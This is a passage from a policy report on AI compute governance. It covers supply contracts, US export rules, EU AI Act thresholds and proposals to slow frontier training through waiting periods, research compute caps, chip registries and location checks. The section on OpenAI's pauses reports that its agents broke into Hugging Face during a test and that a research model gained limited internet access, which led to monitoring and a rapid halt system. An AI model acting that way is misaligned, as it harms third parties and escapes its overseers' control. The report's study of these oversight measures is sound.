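Outsiders learned of the new terms from Anthropic, not SpaceX. In July, Cape Fear Advisors predicted in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that SpaceX would have to report any material change publicly and promptly. But SpaceX treats the agreements as ordinary business, which generally exempts them from such reports, and none of its filings between the June prospectus and the end of October named Anthropic. By then, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, Anthropic had overtaken the US government as SpaceX's largest customer.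 Investors might still have had only the June terms if Anthropic had not been preparing its own share sale.

Companies can also agree in advance how a deal will change. Google's contract with SpaceX required SpaceX to provide about 110,000 chips by 30 September. If SpaceX was more than a month late, Google could end the contract or take fewer chips for proportionally less money. Such a clause saves the parties from renegotiating, but only if they foresaw the problem.

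### Standard terms

Suppliers usually reserve the right to change their standard terms. Amazon's 2025 customer agreement let the company change the terms "at any time" by posting a new version. Amazon had to give at least 90 days' notice before weakening an uptime promise, and normally 12 months' notice before discontinuing a service. In its 2025 consumer terms, OpenAI promised 30 days' notice of changes that "materially adversely impact" users. Other changes took effect as soon as OpenAI posted them. Under both agreements, customers accepted the new terms by continuing to use the service.

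A supplier can often ration capacity without changing its terms, because many contracts leave usage limits to its discretion. Anthropic cut its subscribers' peak-hour allowances in late March 2026. In May, after it secured SpaceX's chips, it reversed the cuts and doubled the five-hour limits on Claude Code, its coding agent, for paying subscribers (HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026)). Customers had no vote on either change, although some had put pressure on Anthropic by moving their work to OpenAI's Codex.

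Courts and consumer law set some limits on how companies can change their terms and services. In 2007 a US federal appeals court held that a telephone company could not bind an existing customer to new terms just by posting them on its website, because customers have no duty to keep checking for changes. EU law gives consumers more protection. A company needs a valid reason, allowed for in the contract, to change a digital service beyond what is needed to keep it working as promised. If the change makes the service significantly worse, the consumer can usually cancel free of charge within 30 days.

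A startup that rents chips does not get this protection, because it is a business. In Britain, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets some business customers challenge a standard term that allows a supplier to deliver something substantially different from what the customer reasonably expected. But the startup might run out of money before a court decides the case.

### Why US export rules can take effect before public comment

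Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule, consider public comments and usually wait 30 days before the final version takes effect. Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from these steps. BIS can therefore issue an interim final rule, which binds companies at once, and take comments afterwards.

BIS put its remote-access rule into effect on 19 November 2026, days after releasing it. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the public can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS would then have 29 days to consider the comments and correct the rule before the 17 February licensing deadline for existing data centres. According to WilmerHale, exporters can complete shipments under the old rules if the goods were already on their way on 19 November and arrive within 30 days.

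BIS has taken much longer to revise such rules in the past. It issued an interim rule on advanced chips in October 2022 and published a revised version a year later. Companies spent that year complying with an interim rule they had criticised. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024) describes the revision as partly a response to public comments.

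BIS can act even faster by letter, telling a single company that it needs a licence for particular products or customers without first publishing a rule. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20, a chip designed for China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, largely for stock it could no longer sell. The November rule lets BIS use such letters for its new data-centre controls too.

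BIS cannot expand its own powers, however. If a court ruled that the Export Control Reform Act does not cover renting out computing time, BIS would need Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act or a similar law.

### The Affiliates Rule

BIS can suspend a rule as quickly as it introduces one. Its Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025 and extended the restrictions on listed companies to any foreign company at least half owned by one or more of them. For example, if two companies on the Entity List owned 30 and 20 per cent of a data-centre operator in Singapore, the operator faced the same restrictions as its listed owners. Those restrictions no longer applied to the operator six weeks later, when BIS suspended the rule.

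BIS suspended the rule for one year because of a trade truce that the United States and China reached in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. In return, China suspended its export restrictions on rare earths, a group of metals that electronics manufacturers need (Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026)). BIS scheduled the rule to return automatically on 10 November 2026 and estimated that the suspension would save exporters 245 licence applications (Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025)).

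In late September 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the truce would continue until 10 January 2027. His announcement did not change BIS's regulations, and exporters had to assume that the suspension of the Affiliates Rule would continue too, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026). BIS issued the extension on 5 November, four days before the suspension would have ended (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027*, 2026). Unless BIS acts again, the rule will return in January.

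BIS had invited comments on the Affiliates Rule but did not consider them when it suspended the rule or extended the suspension, though it has promised to consider them in later rules (Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026)). China's government has therefore influenced the rule more than the exporters who commented on it. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of Affiliates Rule expansion* pointed out that the US government could keep using the rule as a bargaining tool. This makes planning difficult for exporters, who must prepare to check their customers' ownership even though the rule may never return.

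### How the EU can move its threshold

The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers granted by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Article 97 of the Act requires the Commission to consult experts from every member state first, and the Commission normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment.

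*Article 97* gives Parliament and the Council three months to object to a change by the Commission, and either can extend this by another three. Blocking the change takes 361 of Parliament's 720 members or a qualified majority of governments. Either institution can withdraw the Commission's power to make such changes at any time, though this does not undo changes already in force (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 97*).

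This procedure is probably fast enough to keep up with better algorithms. If the Commission took six months to prepare a change and the objection period lasted three, the process would take nine months. At the rate Epoch AI estimated in 2024, the compute needed for a given level of performance would fall by slightly more than half in that time. The Commission could allow for this by setting the new threshold lower than it would for current models.

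Changing the AI Act's duties, fines or main deadlines requires a new law. The Commission proposed one, the Digital Omnibus, on 19 November 2025 (Mondaq's *EU AI Act*). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is dated 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, 250 days after the proposal. That was quick compared with the original Act, which took more than three years. But one of the amendment's main purposes was to postpone duties on high-risk AI systems, and it took effect only six days before those duties were due to begin on 2 August. Companies therefore had to prepare for duties that many of them would not face until December 2027 (National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026)).

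In California, only the legislature can change the definitions in SB 53, including the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The state has no equivalent to the delegated act, but from January 2027 its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

### Who votes in public programmes and communities?

Users of public supercomputers can usually give advice on access rules but not vote on them. In July 2025, the NSF excluded researchers without an institution from ACCESS. A retired scientist who lost access could complain, but was no longer among the users whose views ACCESS collects.

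Companies and researchers in an MLCommons working group choose the tests for the MLPerf benchmarks, normally by consensus. For the training results published in June 2025, they replaced a test based on GPT-3, a model from 2020, with one based on the largest version of Llama 3.1. The new test is closer to current practice but takes more compute to run, which favours companies with large clusters. A small chip maker can join the working group and object, but it may not be able to afford to run the test that the others choose.

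On Akash, anyone with enough tokens for a deposit can propose a change, which token holders then vote on. In August 2023, token holders approved an upgrade that let customers pay for computing in USDC, a token worth one US dollar. The upgrade also introduced a fee of 20 per cent on leases paid in USDC and 4 per cent on leases paid in Akash's own token. Voters stood to gain if the lower fee increased demand for their token. Customers without tokens could not vote against the higher fee.

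### Speed against participation

The best argument for changing rules quickly is that advance notice lets people act before a rule applies to them. If BIS had first published the remote-access rule as a proposal and allowed 60 days for comments, a Chinese developer could have rented 2,000 H100s as soon as the proposal appeared. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, those chips would have performed about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of the comment period, more than DeepSeek-V3's main training run used. Chip makers can also adapt quickly. After the October 2022 controls, Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips that it could sell to China without a licence, and BIS took a year to restrict them.

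This argument is weaker for arrangements that already exist. Data centres' current Chinese tenants can keep their chips during the 90-day licensing window, which is longer than a 60-day comment period would have been. BIS could have stopped new deals immediately and consulted operators about the rules for existing ones.

Consultation is valuable mainly because the people who must follow a rule know things that the people who write it do not. During a consultation, an operator with two Chinese tenants, each just below the remote-access rule's limit, could have asked whether BIS would count their chips together. It may now have to apply for a licence it might not need or risk breaking the law by accident.

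Consultation matters most to people who have no alternative. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or try to change it, which he called voice. An AI company's customers can leave if a competitor has spare capacity, which gives the company some reason to treat them well. A Malaysian data centre cannot escape an American export rule by changing suppliers. Its owners cannot vote in American elections either, so submitting comments is one of the few ways they can influence the rule directly.

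However, consultation tends to favour people who are already organised. Chip makers have a trade association to write their comments, while a startup that needs 120 GPUs for two months probably has nobody to spare. Long procedures also benefit those who gain from the existing rule, because these people can delay a change by raising one objection after another.

Governments can combine speed with consultation by making urgent rules temporary. BIS can already control newly identified technologies at once, but the control lapses after a year unless BIS extends it or adopts a permanent one. An emergency rule on compute could also expire after six months unless BIS had published a response to the comments. Congress would have to require that response, because a deadline alone does not guarantee it. When the Affiliates Rule's suspension was about to end in November 2026, BIS extended it by two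 months and put off dealing with the comments.

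## What rules are proposed for slowing or steering frontier training?

The compute thresholds now in force impose duties on developers but do not limit how quickly they may train stronger models. In 2026 the leaders of some of the largest laboratories began to ask for such limits. They worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. According to Scientific American, Claude already writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. If this cycle speeds up, developers could create dangerous models before they know how to control them. Supporters of a deliberate slowdown call it pacing.

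The main proposals would affect compute in different ways, and most need new legal powers.

| Proposal | Effect on compute | Who would enforce it | New legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to block training | A developer could not use its chips for a run that an agency judged too risky | A US agency | An act of Congress |
| Waiting period | For 60 to 90 days, a much stronger model could not help to build the next one | A US agency | An act of Congress |
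| Cap on research compute | A developer could use only a set amount of compute for AI research | A US agency | An act of Congress |
| Common limits | Developers would stop at an agreed level of ability until they met safety conditions | The developers themselves | Possibly protection from competition law |
| Chips conditional on oversight | Developers and countries outside the scheme could not buy advanced chips | National regulators and an international agency | New laws and a treaty |
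| Allied training project | The largest runs would move to shared, secure sites | The participating governments | An agreement between allies, and probably new laws |
| Manchester Compact | None directly | The governments that sign it | None at first |

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A day later it had more than 1,200 signatures (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for a slowdown, in case the world needed one later, but they were not calling for a pause (Shivam, *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*).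 OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company (statement quoted in Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

The letter did not specify what a slowdown would involve. Fist, Khan and colleagues describe one option in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The government would define the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If developers passed it, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing models, so the chips would keep running but on different tasks. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of a slowdown outweigh the harms, so they mostly recommend preparations that would be worth making anyway, such as better technology for verifying agreements.

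### Amodei's plan

In September, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and industry set the pace together, and that the United States seek an agreement with China. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a US law covering risk assessments, compulsory testing, evaluators inside each company, a speed limit on self-improvement, and rules on the overall pace.

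The first three would mainly give the government information. But the government could also act on the test results by blocking a model's release, its use inside the company or its training. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the state laws in California, New York and Illinois let a regulator stop a training run. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei proposes that a qualified agency set capability thresholds that a model could not pass without matching improvements in safety. One candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the Commerce Department that tests models. Amodei does not suggest values for the thresholds.

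The speed limit is a waiting period before a developer can use a much stronger new model to develop the next one. Under a 60-day wait, a developer that finished such a model on 1 March would have to keep using the previous model for this work until 30 April. Its researchers could use the new model for safety research immediately, and the agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. It has also delayed the start of its next large training run from November to January, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

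These waits would probably gain less time than Amodei hopes for. In September he argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. A developer loses little while it waits, because the model it already uses for research is only slightly weaker than the new one. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. In the same forecasting model, Anthropic's six-week training delay would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime. Both papers rely on this model,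 which was built by Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, so their estimates are not independent. Lifland describes the uncertainty as high.

Lifland would rather cap the compute developers use for AI research. A cap would apply all year, while a waiting period would apply only after a company trained a much stronger model. If a law had halved the compute Anthropic used for training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026, the company would have had about $3 billion worth left over for customers or exempt safety work. But Anthropic runs all its work on one shared pool of compute, so an inspector would have to decide which jobs counted as research. A company could also relabel an experiment as a product test.

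None of these rules would reduce what developers owe their suppliers. If an agency blocked a training run for six months, Anthropic would still have to meet its contractual minimum with Amazon and pay rent to Broadcom. The loss would be smaller during a shortage, because Anthropic could use many of the chips to serve customers it would otherwise turn away. If demand fell, the company would be paying for chips it could use neither for training nor for serving customers. A pacing law might therefore need to specify who bears that cost.

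Other critics want Congress to go further. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Lifland favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. Zvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei gives no reason for this last belief and does not say whether a pause would be desirable if every country joined it.

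President Trump might veto a pacing law, even one based on the milder plan. He has opposed broad restrictions on AI development, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes. The incoming Democratic Congress would need two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to override a veto.

### Limits agreed between developers

OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on limits themselves. In an essay published on 22 November, Pachocki suggested common thresholds that no developer would cross until researchers could better understand and monitor their models. OpenAI made a similar proposal a week later in *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman co-wrote.

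The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 ÷ typical probability the model gave to the token that actually came next

"Typical" here means the geometric mean. A model that typically gives the right token a probability of 25 per cent has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it 50 per cent has a perplexity of 2. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Perplexity has an advantage over counting FLOP because it falls with better algorithms as well as with more chips. But all developers would have to test their models on the same text, and none of the models could have seen it in training. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at a task without improving its predictions of ordinary text. OpenAI would therefore use other tests alongside perplexity, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence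 Control Question* (2026). Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be.

Such an agreement could break competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need the government's support. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act can protect companies that follow a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence. Congress designed it to mobilise industry, so using it for an agreement to slow down would be new.

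### What OpenAI did alone

A developer can pause its own training without anyone's permission, and OpenAI did so twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. In August it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which added an estimated 20 per cent to the compute used for the inference it monitored.

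OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, then resumed with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system, introduced since then, that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the pause, argues that developers should have to document a run's safety before continuing it.

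These pauses show that a large laboratory can stop quickly and use the time to fix a known problem. But they were short, and OpenAI alone decided when its fixes were good enough to resume. It said that the September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it did not know whether its rivals followed comparable standards. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) notes that since 2025 OpenAI's safety rules have reserved its right to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

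Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the laboratories' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Two laboratories might both prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it must keep releasing new models to stay competitive, and it has said that a pause would hold only if the other leading laboratories took part. It did delay its next training run alone, but only by weeks. Google released four Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November.

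### Chips in return for oversight

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how governments might regulate frontier training by making access to chips depend on compliance. Developers would first have to notify their government of frontier training runs, and later submit risk assessments or obtain approval, as rocket launch operators do. They would also have to meet security standards, report how they used their data centres and let independent bodies test their models. A developer that refused could not acquire enough advanced chips for a frontier run.

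Belfield would extend the same bargain to countries. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, would certify each country's rules, and countries without certified rules could not import the best chips. Belfield argues that this could be easier to enforce than nuclear controls, because many steps in making AI chips are each done by only one to three companies, whereas each controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

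The United States already has part of the necessary power. BIS can attach conditions to export licences, and it requires Chinese buyers of H200s to screen their own customers. It could similarly ask foreign buyers for safety commitments. But an American developer that buys chips for a data centre in Texas needs no export licence, so Congress would have to create a domestic licence. The US reporting duties that Belfield hoped to build on ended when President Trump revoked the executive order behind them. Belfield expected the full system to take years or decades.

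Belfield suggests that the United States and its allies run the largest training projects together, with private companies, at heavily protected sites. Belfield projects that a frontier run could take 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, which only the richest companies and states could afford. *The Compute Coalition*, a June 2026 Carnegie report by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, also proposes that democracies share compute. Because so much of that compute is in the United States, other members would depend heavily on Washington unless the agreement guaranteed their access, as a supply contract does. In return, they could offer electricity, building sites or parts of the chip supply chain.

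On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", a set of principles on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these principles would limit compute, but disclosure and independent checks would make it easier to verify a later agreement that did.

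### How could inspectors check compliance?

Inspectors would first need to know where the chips are. A chip registry would record each advanced chip's serial number, owner and location, and owners would have to report every sale or move. Inspectors could then visit a data centre and check a random sample:

chance of finding a missing chip = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number checked)

If a tenth of the 50,000 chips at a site had disappeared, an inspector who checked 30 at random would have a 96 per cent chance of noticing. If one in a hundred had disappeared, the inspector would have to check about 300 for a similar chance. Random checks are therefore much better at finding large diversions than small ones.

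Location reporting would reduce the number of visits. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times its signed reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in southern Malaysia could answer a server in Singapore within a few milliseconds. The same chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds. Its owner could delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software of this kind, which customers could choose to install.

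The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to include location checks in controlled chips. These checks cannot show what a chip is being used for. The bill had not become law by the end of November 2026, when Amodei was still asking for it, and it will lapse in January 2027 if the current Congress does not pass it.

Workload records, such as cloud companies' bills, could help with that. Belfield describes a method that reveals less about customers, in which an auditor sends puzzles to randomly chosen chips. If a chip that is supposed to be idle does not answer in time, someone may be using it for an undeclared run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work. The method would be less useful where chips are almost always busy with legitimate jobs, as they are in a shortage.

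The most intrusive option is a chip that enforces the limit. It might stop after a set number of operations unless it received a new digital licence, or be unable to join a cluster above a certain size. Such chips could work even where inspectors had no access, but manufacturers would need years to design them and replace existing stock. Ansari found that software controls on inference are closer to deployment, but they would not stop a government that ran the model itself.

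### Would the rules protect the companies that asked for them?

Some critics suspect Amodei of trying to regulate Anthropic's competitors. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion article, argues that the plan would rely on auditors from a safety movement with close financial ties to Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video startup, argues more broadly that if only companies with large legal departments fall under the rules, those companies will also write them and keep newcomers out.

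The plan exempts smaller companies, which partly answers this objection. But a startup would come under the rules just as it caught up with the leaders, when it would threaten them most. However, a waiting period mostly burdens whoever is ahead. Anthropic's own version covers only models that advance the frontier, so a follower could train a model as good as Claude and use it for research immediately. A law could address the criticism of the auditors by barring evaluators with financial links to the companies they inspect. Zvi has the opposite worry, that the reports and audits will be ineffective because a company can write whatever it thinks the law requires.

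### Could a government misuse the power to stop training?

An agency that can block training could block it for the wrong reasons. Le Pogam complains that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but never discusses how to control the officials in charge. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude supports this concern, because a government able to block training could have used that power to pressure the company.

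Amodei asks for a well-defined procedure that would prevent secret or arbitrary decisions. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid disputed judgements while the science of assessing AI risk is so weak, but would still rather trust a government than companies with a stake in the answer. Congress could reduce the danger of arbitrary decisions by letting developers appeal to the courts, although it mostly barred such appeals for export licences. It could also set the same numerical cap for everyone, which would leave officials less room for favouritism than deciding whether one company's model is safe enough, but would sometimes stop harmless research.

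The 2024 report by Sastry and colleagues, as summarised in Tom's Hardware's *AI researchers discuss risks and potential regulations*, warned that reports on cloud customers could expose private or commercially sensitive information, and that a criminal who gained control of a remote off switch could disable legitimate users' chips. Limiting the rules to the largest clusters would leave most people's computing alone but would not remove the security risk, since those clusters also serve hospitals, banks and millions of other customers. As long as inspections and location checks are enough, that risk is a good reason to prefer them to remote switches.

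### Would China take the lead?

If American laboratories slowed down and Chinese ones did not, the Chinese laboratories could catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind. It estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese laboratories could not learn from American ones, for example by training on American models' answers or adopting proven American methods. An American slowdown would leave them less to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it, and that holding back finished models for safety tests might not shrink it at all.

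Over the thirteen years to 2024, the compute used to train leading systems doubled about every five and a half months. As a rough estimate, a limit that halved an American laboratory's compute would set it back by about that long, nearly all of the current American lead. ChinaTalk's conclusion depends on Chinese laboratories slowing down too. They might, because they are short of chips and rely on American advances, but nobody has tested this. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any plausible American lead, so an agreement with China would be necessary. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes a joint pause by the two countries, with measures to stop either from cheating. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the proposal to a fairy tale, because it requires political leaders to set aside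 self-interest all at once.

### Can a limit on compute last?

Better algorithms would weaken a fixed cap on training compute, just as they weaken the thresholds. At the rate of improvement Epoch AI estimated in 2024, a government would have to lower the cap by about 65 per cent a year to hold performance steady. Belfield accepts that the case for these institutions would be much weaker if algorithms improved greatly or if developers could easily spread training across many small sites.

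A cap on research compute holds up somewhat better, because researchers need chips for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Thresholds based on perplexity or tested abilities avoid the problem, but a regulator can apply them only after a developer has trained at least part of the model. A workable law would probably need both a compute limit that an inspector can check before a run starts and ability tests during training that can stop a run even if it is within the limit.
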